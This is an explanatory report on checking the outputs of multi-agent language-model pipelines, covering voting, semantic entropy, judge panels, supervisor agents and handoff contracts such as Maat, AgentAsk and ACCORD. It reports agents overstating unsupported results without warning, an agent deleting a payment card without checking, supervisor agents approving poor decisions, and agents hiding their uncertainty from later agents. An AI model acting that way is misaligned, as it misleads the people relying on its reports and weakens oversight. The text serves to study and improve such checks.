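These runs didn't crash, because the software stops only when the code breaks one of its rules. If the agent calls a function that exists but returns the wrong quantity, or forgets to convert the units, CAMB still returns a smooth curve. The agent system could work on a task for up to 50 rounds, so it could presumably repair code that had produced an error message, but a wrong curve didn't produce one. GPT-4o mini without the agent system had a single attempt, and about 91% of its runs failed to produce a valid file. The agent system therefore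 produced files that looked fine in many cases where the model alone would have visibly failed, but it was little more accurate until it had the documentation.

On one task the system scored 0.09 even with full access, mostly because it left out an option that controls how CAMB scales its output. This made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The documentation didn't say which units to use for that quantity. A rule that gives the expected range should easily catch an error this large, but someone who knows the subject has to write the rule.

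### A measurement that the data can't support

Rawat and Flek also gave CMBAgent four research problems in a mode where specialised agents plan, carry out and criticise the work. In the first, it analysed supernova data to estimate dark energy's share of the universe and how fast the universe is expanding. A supernova can look faint because it is far away or because it gives off little light, so the data can't determine the expansion rate without an independent measurement of the supernova's true brightness.

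The four completed runs got the share of dark energy right, averaging 0.722 compared with a published value of 0.72. But they also reported the expansion rate as if they had measured it, in one run as 69.99 ± 0.34 km/s/Mpc. A reader would have no reason to trust one number more than the other. A grounding check that compared the report with the analysis output would find both numbers there.

The agent deserves less blame than Rawat and Flek suggest. They criticise it for adding the expansion rate unprompted, but the prompt in their appendix asks for both quantities. They also attribute the result to the range of 50 to 90 that the agent allowed for the rate, but a flat range that wide would by itself give an uncertainty of about 11.5, not 0.34. The narrow result more likely comes from a value for true brightness that astronomers had already assumed when they converted the observations into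 distances. Still, the agent should have warned that the data couldn't establish the rate, and it didn't do so in any run.

The second problem was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. Five runs gave answers that differed by a factor of several hundred, and all were far from the published value. One run's output mentioned the stretched shape of its results, but none included a warning that the estimate was unreliable. Each problem had at most five runs, so these results are examples and can't be used as a failure rate.

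### A forecast with little behind it

A later agent in a chain can also treat an earlier agent's text as evidence when that text contains hardly any. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents estimated probabilities for 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They could see the market's details and past prices but could not search the web. In one arrangement, a chain, a researcher passed its findings to an analyst, which passed an analysis to a forecaster.

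One question was whether the Buffalo Bills would beat a points spread of 7.5, and the market put the chance at 50.2%. The other four arrangements gave 50%, which in effect added nothing. The chain gave 25%, and the Bills then beat the spread. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the 25% to the chain's structure. The first two stages produced some analysis with no real evidence in it, and the forecaster committed to a number without checking whether the analysis had any substance.

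The outcome alone proves little. Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and lower scores are better. The chain scored (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 on this question, and the others scored 0.25. If the Bills had failed to beat the spread, the chain would have scored 0.0625 and looked like the best forecaster. Its mistake, whatever the outcome, was moving 25 percentage points away from the market price without a good reason.

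Nechepurenko and Shuvalov picked this question as a case study because the five arrangements disagreed so much on it, so it doesn't show that chains forecast badly in general. Over all 100 questions, the chain had the best average Brier score, 0.153, compared with 0.159 to 0.181 for the other arrangements, although the differences are too small to be reliable. The market scored 0.152. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov both work at a company, Devnull FZCO, and tested only one model.

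A format check would accept either 25% or 50%, and so would a plausibility check, since 25% is an ordinary probability for a sporting event. A grounding check might even score the 25% higher, because it comes with a supporting analysis. The forecaster needed a report of whether the researcher had found any evidence about the match. A required field for that evidence, which the researcher could leave empty, would have shown that there was none.

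### Contracts judged by their first pages

In June 2025, ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, had written a script that used older OpenAI models to review contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The script was a single-model pipeline, not a chain of agents, but it worked in two steps. For each contract, the model first extracted details such as the value, then judged whether the VA could do without the contract. If so, the script labelled it "munchable".

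In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words, according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts. That would be a little over three pages of the building survey. ProPublica describes those opening pages as a sparse summary. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

In one case, the model entered "not found" in every field and still labelled the contract munchable. Its explanation cited a lack of evidence of direct clinical support, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and it described the lifts as critical safety devices. ProPublica doesn't say where in the contract that description appeared, so the cut may not explain this mistake. A simple rule could still have stopped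 the output by rejecting any verdict when every field was "not found".

The model also got contract values wrong, putting about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Checking only that the number appeared in the text would not have caught such an error. But the correct values were in public databases, and $34 million is suspicious when it appears 1,100 times, even if it looks reasonable for any one contract.

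The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This doesn't show that the script caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before termination and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. The VA said that its employees, including contracting experts, review each decision several times. But staff members told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. It is also unclear how much of each contract the reviewers read. A reviewer who saw only the script's summary would have lacked the same evidence as the model, and would have had to open the full contract to find the sentence about the lifts.

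## Agreement between models as a test of correctness

A developer who has nothing to check an answer against can ask the same model again, or ask other models, and compare the answers. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If five agents add up the same column of figures, those that add correctly will get the same total, while two that make mistakes will probably make different ones. The method only works if errors differ in this way. When they do, agreement suggests that an answer is right, and disagreement is a reason to look more closely.

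### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers is harder when they are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by measuring disagreement between meanings. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with the usual randomness in its output switched on.
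2. Sort the answers into groups by meaning. A language model compares two answers, and they go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Find each group's share of the probability, p, either from the probabilities that the model gave its answers or simply by counting them. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups.

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If they split seven to three between two meanings, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. In one example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

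Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of tasks and models, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models that are now several generations old. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, and entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691. Semantic entropy sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, the method treated them as different in meaning and reported uncertainty where there was none.

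The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that can change with the random seed. They explicitly exclude repeated errors learned from incorrect training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They also withheld the source passages from the models, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. An agent in a chain usually has a source text. If that text gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion, like the altered text in the financial experiment, all ten samples will probably repeat the figure and the entropy will be about 0.

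### The arithmetic of voting

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim for agreement in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system, developed at the company Lyzr, splits a job into small steps and gives each step to five agents, preferably running on different companies' models. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of thirteen.

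Suppose each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

Five mediocre agents would therefore do better than one good agent with an error rate of 1%. In one of the paper's cases, the agents reconcile an invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract. When one of five agents summed a column incorrectly, the system added four more, and the vote ended eight to one. Voting catches this kind of slip well because nothing in the invoice led the other agents to the same mistake.

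The paper reports 3.4 errors per million steps across three business uses, but this figure seems to be calculated rather than counted. According to an appendix, the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula used above. But for thirteen independent agents with 5% error, that formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4. The system also stops at five agents when the first vote is clear. If the five were independent, four or more would be wrong together about 30 times in a million, so if their wrong answers matched, the system would miss its target before calling in more agents.

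If the five agents always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time and the other four agents add nothing. The same is true of checks. In the earlier example where 5% of outputs are wrong, a check with 60% detection and 10% false alarms leaves errors in 2.3% of the outputs it passes. Suppose a developer adds a second check of the same quality and stops whatever either one flags:

| | Errors independent | Errors always shared |
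|---|---|---|
| Majority of five agents, each wrong 5% of the time | 0.12% wrong | 5% wrong |
| Outputs that pass both checks | 1.0% wrong | 2.3% wrong |

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. Patel and colleagues model this by supposing that with probability ρ all the agents share the same fate, and that otherwise they err independently:

error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × (error of one agent).

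The paper reports a correlation of about 0.4 when all the agents run on one model and 0.08 when they run on different model families. At 0.08, the formula gives an error rate of 0.5% for five agents, more than four times the advertised figure, and 0.4% for thirteen, which is 4,000 errors per million. The paper states that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 and still meet the target of 3.4 errors per million, but its formula for the tolerable correlation gives one minus the right answer. By the paper's own bound, eleven agents miss the target even with no correlation, and thirteen can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

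### How often models err together

Resampling a single model should give the least independent votes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that resampling can't reveal. They call these errors self-consistent, meaning that the model's main answer is wrong and fifteen further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this trend holds for newer models, resampling can find a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow.

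In tests on four models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy compares samples, so it was bound to score low on errors that Tan and colleagues had selected because their samples agreed. But a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and doesn't compare samples, also did worse on self-consistent errors. When trained and tested on the same kind of question, it scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

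Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test by adding a classifier that used a second model's activations. Detection was best when the second model was large and from a different family.

This seems to conflict with the largest study of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

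Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues looked at all of one model's self-consistent errors, many of which a larger model would avoid. So a second model can often catch the first one's mistake, but when both are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A developer who picks the most accurate models for a panel may therefore get models that tend to make the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, because accurate models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong.

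Shared errors also distort judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

For a panel of judges that only pass or flag an output, the main question is whether they fail on the same items. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the standard formula. If N voters are each right with probability p, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share that votes correctly is

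p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The variance shrinks towards zero as N grows if the voters are independent, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if they are correlated. A panel of N correlated voters therefore has the same variance as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the panel gets.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the formula, adding more such judges would never make them equivalent to five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, so its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about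 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. The two judges that missed the same altered figures in the financial experiment were therefore not unusual.

A vote can even do worse than one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if the questions have four options, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. That would undercut the paper's inference that the models collectively know the answer. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because a developer needs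 questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

Voting across models can still be better than resampling one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared the two methods using equally accurate models, and the mixed panel chose the right answer more often when its members' errors were less correlated. Even then, agreement among the resampled model's answers could track correctness more closely than agreement among the panel's.

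### Agreement on the same incomplete input

Using different models helps against errors that come from the models, but not against errors in the input they all share. Suppose the housing association replaces its single researcher agent with five, each running on a different company's model, and gives them all the truncated survey. All five read twenty pages about dry walls and sound foundations and report that the building has no serious defect.

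In the earlier example of a hundred surveys, five memos were wrong because the upload had lost the page reporting a serious defect. Each of the five researchers would fail on exactly those five surveys, so each researcher and the majority vote would have an error rate of 5%. This is the right-hand column of the table, and it can occur even if the models don't resemble one another. Their errors may be independent for any given file but strongly correlated across files, because a truncated file makes all of them fail at once. As the association adds voters, the vote settles on the answer such models usually give for that file, which is wrong if the deciding page is missing.

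The correlations measured on benchmarks probably understate the problem for chains. Those tests mostly gave every model a complete question, so they measure how similar the models are but not what happens when a handoff loses information.

Missing input sometimes causes disagreement. If the task asks for the cost of repairing the roof, an agent that never saw page 31 has to refuse or invent a figure, and five agents would probably invent different ones. In the aquarium problem that gave no price for the fish, a second run might not have entered them at $20. But if the task asks for a list of defects, no agent has to guess, so all five give the same list without the rotten timbers. Comparing answers can therefore reveal missing input when an agent must make something up to fill the gap, but is very unlikely to when the answer looks complete without the missing fact.

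### Using disagreement to decide whom to ask

Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, use disagreement to decide what a team of agents should do next. In their system, HASSUM, a managing agent called the CEO gives subtasks to worker agents. For each response, the software draws four more samples from the worker and calculates semantic entropy and semantic density. Semantic density measures how close together the samples lie as vectors, and it tends to be low when the answers are vague. The CEO accepts a response if its density is at least 0.8 and its entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise it usually rewords the question, tries another worker or consults several at once.

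One test question asks whether the television judge Judith Sheindlin and the founder of the University of Pittsburgh were similar. The first attempt named the wrong founder, and its two parts had densities of 0.75 and 0.72. The CEO agent asked again, consulted a specialist agent and eventually got the right answer. Without the two measures, the CEO agent accepted the wrong founder and answered incorrectly.

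The same question also shows how a wrong answer can pass. When Knowlton and colleagues switched off entropy, the worker's first answer, based on the wrong founder, had a density of 0.65. The second answer still had the wrong founder, but its density was 0.803, so the CEO accepted it. With density switched off, an answer with the wrong founder passed with an entropy of 1.01.

Knowlton and colleagues describe this last case as a confident, consistent error, but an entropy of 1.01 is not low. Five samples that share one meaning have an entropy of 0, and five that split two, two and one among three meanings have an entropy of 1.05. The limit of 1.1 therefore accepts answers even when the samples disagree three ways, and a lower limit might have caught this error. When the researchers tried lower limits, accuracy generally rose, but the CEO had to ask again more often.

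| Benchmark | Accuracy without the measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (refusing harmful requests) | 25% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | 70% | 78% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47% | 55% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue (linking facts from several texts) | 55% | 45% |
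| HotpotQA (linking facts from several texts) | 68% | 54% |

Scores on two further benchmarks, on law and long deductions, changed by one point. Knowlton and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and the workers were usually small models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Still, the losses on the last two benchmarks are large. On those benchmarks, the CEO's repeated questions corrected few errors and turned many right answers into wrong ones, mostly because the workers repeated the same mistaken reasoning. These tasks also most resemble the work of an agent chain, in which one agent must find the right fact before another can use it.

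Fewer responses from stronger workers exceeded the entropy limit. With GPT-5.4 as the worker, average entropy on StrategyQA fell from 0.95 to 0.06, but accuracy was 78%, the same as with the small models. Knowlton and colleagues conclude that their method lets weak workers match strong ones. An average of 0.06 also means that at most about 5% of GPT-5.4's responses can have exceeded the limit, yet 22% of the final answers were wrong. Most of those errors probably passed the entropy test because the samples agreed, as Tan and colleagues would predict.

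### When every answer is the same

HASSUM cannot act when the samples agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied such cases in medicine. On three sets of exam-style questions, eight candidate answers all agreed on 55 to 59% of the questions, and 13 to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set for experts, agreement was rarer, but 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. When the system also retrieved documents that contradicted the answer, it overturned 3 to 6% of the right answers and 14 to 27% of the wrong ones, which left most wrong answers in place. Irrelevant documents overturned 1% of the wrong answers, so the effect came from the documents' content rather than the extra text.

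Anthropic saw a similar problem in a small shop in its offices, run by an AI agent called Claudius. *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that Claudius had been giving away too many discounts and free items, so for the second phase Anthropic added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, to approve its financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same underlying model. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full price of an item with each refund or credit.

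The approval rate alone doesn't prove that the supervision was poor, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests were reasonable. A clearer example came when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

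Anthropic attributes the supervisor's blind spots to the shared model, although it never tried a different model in the role. It found it more useful to have a fixed procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and quoted delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

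## Contracts and questions at the handoff

Adding more agents doesn't help if they all read the same truncated survey. The system has to detect or fill the gap before the next agent starts work. Developers can check each handoff against written rules, have a model ask the sender about anything unclear, or make an agent look up missing facts before it acts.

### Comparing each handoff with a contract

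In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a program that compares each handoff with an anchor, a written statement of what the workflow is allowed to do. The comparison uses no language model, so the same handoff always gets the same verdict under the same rules.

In a small demonstration of Maat, one agent takes an order, a second sets the price and a third writes the invoice. The contract allows a discount of up to 10%, but the pricing agent gives 40%. Maat stops the handoff because the discount breaks this rule. Without this check, the customer would be undercharged on an invoice that looks normal because its arithmetic is correct.

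Maat has seven gates:

1. Plan validation checks the plan of the workflow.
2. Handoff validation checks, among other things, that a message contains every required field.
3. Depth control sets how thoroughly Maat examines a handoff.
4. Role adherence checks that agents stay within their declared roles.
5. Health monitoring watches for agents that are no longer working properly.
6. A circuit breaker cuts off an agent that keeps failing.
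7. Entity consistency compares names, identifiers and prices across handoffs. In one test it found the same product at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 on three marketplaces.

Maat adds business rules to these gates, such as a limit on discounts. In an insurance test, one of these rules blocked a payout of €1,310 when the contract allowed only €810. The gates in the financial chain also compared numbers with reference values, but Boeing's costs had to be looked up, whereas a company can write down its discount limits before any order arrives.

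The second gate matters most for missing input. If the housing association required an entry on the roof, the chain would halt when a researcher agent left it blank. But the agent could write "no defects found", which is true of the pages it had, and the message would pass. To catch this, the form would need separate entries for "none found" and "not examined", or a field for the page numbers that cover the roof.

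### How often Maat stopped correct work

Elina ran Maat in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. In a third of the 522 trials, the chain ran without Maat. In another third, Maat only logged warnings, and in the rest it could stop the work. Elina planted errors in data that the agents would treat as authoritative, and a program scored each result on seven fixed checks.

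The first version of the paper reported better scores in all six workflows. Elina later found that the scoring programs for three of them gave full marks to any early halt, even if Maat had stopped correct work. Of the 94 halts, all reviewed manually, 45 stopped a planted error, 13 stopped an error nobody had planted, one was a reasonable request for help, and 35 were false alarms. Maat therefore wrongly stopped about one in five of the 174 runs it had the power to stop.

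The corrected scores depend heavily on what one does with "unattributed" halts, which the new scoring can't link to a confirmed error:

| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Score change, unattributed halts left out | Score change, unattributed halts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
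| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

Leaving out the unattributed halts makes Maat look better than it is, because it removes most of the runs in which Maat went wrong. For hospital triage, only 9 of the 25 runs remain. A justified halt also receives the full score, although the customer still has no invoice. Counting all unattributed halts as failures is too harsh, because six of them were in software development, where the manual review found only three false alarms. A person could also release correct work that Maat had stopped. Maat's usefulness therefore depends on what happens after a halt, which the experiment did not test.

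In four workflows, stopping early cut the cost of model calls by 17 to 53% on the runs that Elina kept, because the later agents never ran.

All 35 false alarms came from faults in Maat. In 22 cases, the circuit breaker carried over failures from earlier trials and switched Maat to its strictest setting, which missed source information the agents had supplied. In another eight, Maat couldn't distinguish "none" from "not supplied", so it treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient having no declared allergies, as missing. This is the reverse of the roof problem. Elina has corrected the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet reported new runs.

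### An output that satisfies every rule

Suppose a customer asks for a monthly subscription and the order agent records an annual one. The pricing agent applies the permitted 10% discount to the annual price, the tax is right, and the invoice adds up. Every field is filled, and every handoff contains the word "annual," so the entity check passes. But the customer gets a bill for something they didn't order. Checking against the contract doesn't reveal the error, because the contract specifies which discounts are allowed but doesn't include what this customer asked for by email.

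A rule that compares the order with the email could catch this, but somebody has to think of the rule and decide what should happen when it fires. In Elina's e-commerce workflow, an agent repeatedly counted the same revenue twice. Maat detected the error but was configured to treat it as a warning, so the chain continued. A check can also use the wrong contract. The sales workflow had five customers, and Maat checked all of them against one customer's contract.

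Fixed rules still have an advantage over passing everything on in prose. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how a firm restriction can weaken when one agent rewrites it for the next. In its example, an agent must send a summary to an outside company before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. The next agent needs to know that this blocks the task, and a polite note about the approval may not make that clear. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) addresses a similar problem by proposing a contract rule that forbids an agent from turning an earlier agent's hypothesis into a fact without independent evidence. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce with a program like Maat, because enforcement requires recognising when a sentence has become more certain.

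### Asking about an unclear message

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed AgentAsk, which puts a small language model, the clarifier, at each handoff. The clarifier reads the message and can ask one of the agents a short question before the work continues. To decide what it should look for, annotators examined 824 logs of agents working together and identified four types of error:

| Type | Example | Settled by one question |
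|---|---|---|
| Data gap: a necessary detail is missing | A plan for a text-processing function doesn't cover empty text, which would crash it | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption: a value or structure is wrong | A student reads a third of a 120-page book, then a quarter of the remainder. The agent takes a quarter of the whole book and gets 50 pages left instead of 60 | 75.4% |
| Referential drift: a name or symbol changes its meaning | Tank found 20 fewer eggs than in her own first round, but the agent subtracts 20 from Emma's first-round total | 58.3% |
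| Capability gap: the agent lacks the skill for the step | An analyst asked for a working function describes it in prose, so the clarifier redirects the task to a programmer | 49.5% |

The percentages are less impressive than they sound, because an error counts as settled if the clarifier asked a question and then saw no need for another at that handoff. The error would count as settled even if the sender gave a confident wrong answer and the clarifier accepted it.

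The clarifier's instructions are to ask only when one short question is likely to help, and to stay silent if the answer is obvious from the context or if the next agent can fix the problem without new information. Lin and colleagues first trained it to imitate a stronger model's decisions on logged messages, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour. The clarifier gained a point for a question that needed no follow-up and lost one for a question that did. It gained points for formatting a question properly and lost points for asking too often. The final answer to the task also affected its score.

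Adding a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to generate clarifying questions raised the average accuracy of GPT-4o mini agents by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four agent frameworks, on tests of maths, programming and general knowledge. Using GPT-5 as the clarifier raised accuracy by 4.4 to 4.7 points, and the gain of "up to 4.69%" in the paper's abstract comes from this version. The small clarifier added less than 10% to the cost in every test, compared with 18 to 44% for GPT-5. Lin and colleagues claim that it also added less than 10% to the running time, but their tables show increases of up to 19%.

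Some of the gain may come from the clarifier solving the problem itself. In the book example, it asks whether "one quarter" refers to the remainder after Monday rather than the whole book, which more or less contains the answer. Such help would be harmless in practice, but the experiment would then partly measure the benefit of a second solver, not just of asking questions.

One comparison in the appendix also looks wrong. In all 20 tests, the scores with a clarifier trained by another method match the scores with no clarifier to two decimal places. Either that clarifier never helped, or someone copied the wrong numbers.

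### When the sender doesn't know either

The AgentAsk benchmarks mostly contain everything needed to answer their questions, so the agent that misread the book problem could read it again. In the survey chain, a clarifier might ask the researcher whether the roof has any defects, and the researcher could truthfully reply that its file mentions none. The analyst would then take that reply as confirmation of its false impression.

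AgentAsk's instructions use the same label, "NONE", for a message that is already good enough and for one that a question wouldn't improve. In both cases the message goes to the next agent unchanged. A developer could easily add another option that stops the chain and tells someone that information is missing.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent declare that it has insufficient evidence, and the software records this and passes the case to a person. Like the gap reports in Tallam's benchmark, this makes the missing evidence visible. A developer who sees many such declarations may also learn that a tool or document is missing.

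But the agent first has to recognize that it doesn't know something. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can be unsure which search terms to use, choose some, and pass on only the results, so later agents don't learn that it was unsure. A question might reveal that doubt if the first agent still remembers it. The researcher, however, had no reason to doubt the truncated survey.

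Asking a person can also fail. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) tested a clarifying agent on 200 artificial supply-chain conversations. The agent was good at recognising unclear requests but sometimes stopped asking too early when the reply was ambiguous. CHAP also lets an agent use a default answer if nobody responds in time. If a customer with two orders wants to cancel one, the default could easily be the wrong order, though there would be a record of the guess.

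### Looking before acting

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied single agents that could have found the missing facts themselves. In one example, a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, and the agent orders everything in it without checking.

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks, with GPT-5 mini as the agent. In AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for things like email and shopping. In ALFWorld, they do household tasks in a world described in text. Missing information was the main cause of failure in 11 of the AppWorld runs and 8 of the ALFWorld runs. In another 10 AppWorld runs and 20 ALFWorld runs, the agent had already seen the information it needed but didn't use it.

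The 8 in ALFWorld may not all be cases of acting too soon. A simple script applied the label whenever the agent had never seen the object it needed, or had seen only one of the two it needed, and such an agent may just have searched badly. The AppWorld labels come from Claude Opus 4.6, which read each run and picked the main cause. These labels fit acting too soon better. In one run, for example, an agent deleted a payment card from one app without checking whether other apps had also stored it.

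In AppWorld, ACCORD pauses the agent before any action that changes something, such as placing an order or sending money, so that a second agent can check it. This grounding agent receives the task, the history and the proposed action. It can read from the apps but can't change them. In the shopping example, it would open the cart and find the extra items. If the action conflicts with what it finds, it rejects the action and tells the first agent what to look up before trying again.

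In ALFWorld, the grounding agent reports what the main agent has seen and which places it hasn't searched before each action, without giving a verdict. The main agent then chooses its next action again. Both versions also include instructions that encourage the main agent to explore before it acts.

The share of AppWorld tasks completed rose for every model:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
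|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63.7% → 78.0% | 42.0% → 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% → 81.5% | 63.1% → 69.8% |

In ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini solved 85 of 109 tasks instead of 77, and Qwen3.5-27B solved 96 instead of 88.

Most of the gain for GPT-5 mini came from the instructions, not the grounding agent. With the instructions alone, it completed 72.0% of the standard tasks and 60.4% of the harder ones. The grounding agent added the remaining 6.0 and 2.2 points. This is surprising because an instruction to check tool results made no difference in Kraishan's experiment. Kraishan asked agents to judge a result they already had, while the most useful instruction here told them to open the content when they were unsure of it. Telling an agent to survey all the apps at the start did not help by itself.

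Self-criticism without new evidence didn't help either. When GPT-5 mini reviewed and revised its own proposed actions, it completed 60.1% of the standard tasks, slightly fewer than it completed without the review. Jiang and colleagues often saw it reject good actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps.

Looking things up adds overhead. By the tenth change in a standard task, agents with ACCORD had made about 40 read requests on average, compared with 24 without it. The grounding agent also needs extra model calls, and the paper doesn't report the total overhead.

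ACCORD also lets doubtful actions through. The grounding agent's AppWorld instructions are to approve an action if it still can't determine whether the action is correct, and the software carries out the action anyway after a set number of rejections. This presumably stops agents from getting stuck, but it is a risky default for sending money, and it applies exactly when no available tool can supply the missing fact.

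### Finding out who made the mistake

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, recorded the answer at every stage of a three-agent chain to trace errors to their origin. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works on it, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model that the paper calls both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

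A later agent repairs an answer when it changes it from wrong to right, and harms it when it does the reverse. Measured as shares of all questions rather than of all errors, repair rates ranged from 1.3 to 10.0% and harm rates from 0.3 to 1.9%. Barrak presents these rates as averages over three sets of questions, but they match whole numbers of answers from one set, AGIEval.

On that reading, the planners got 377 of 2,104 answers wrong. Later agents repaired wrong answers 179 times and harmed right ones 30 times, leaving 228 wrong answers at the end, which matches the final accuracy figures. At least 198 of the 228 were wrong from the start, so Barrak is right that most of the remaining errors began with the planner.

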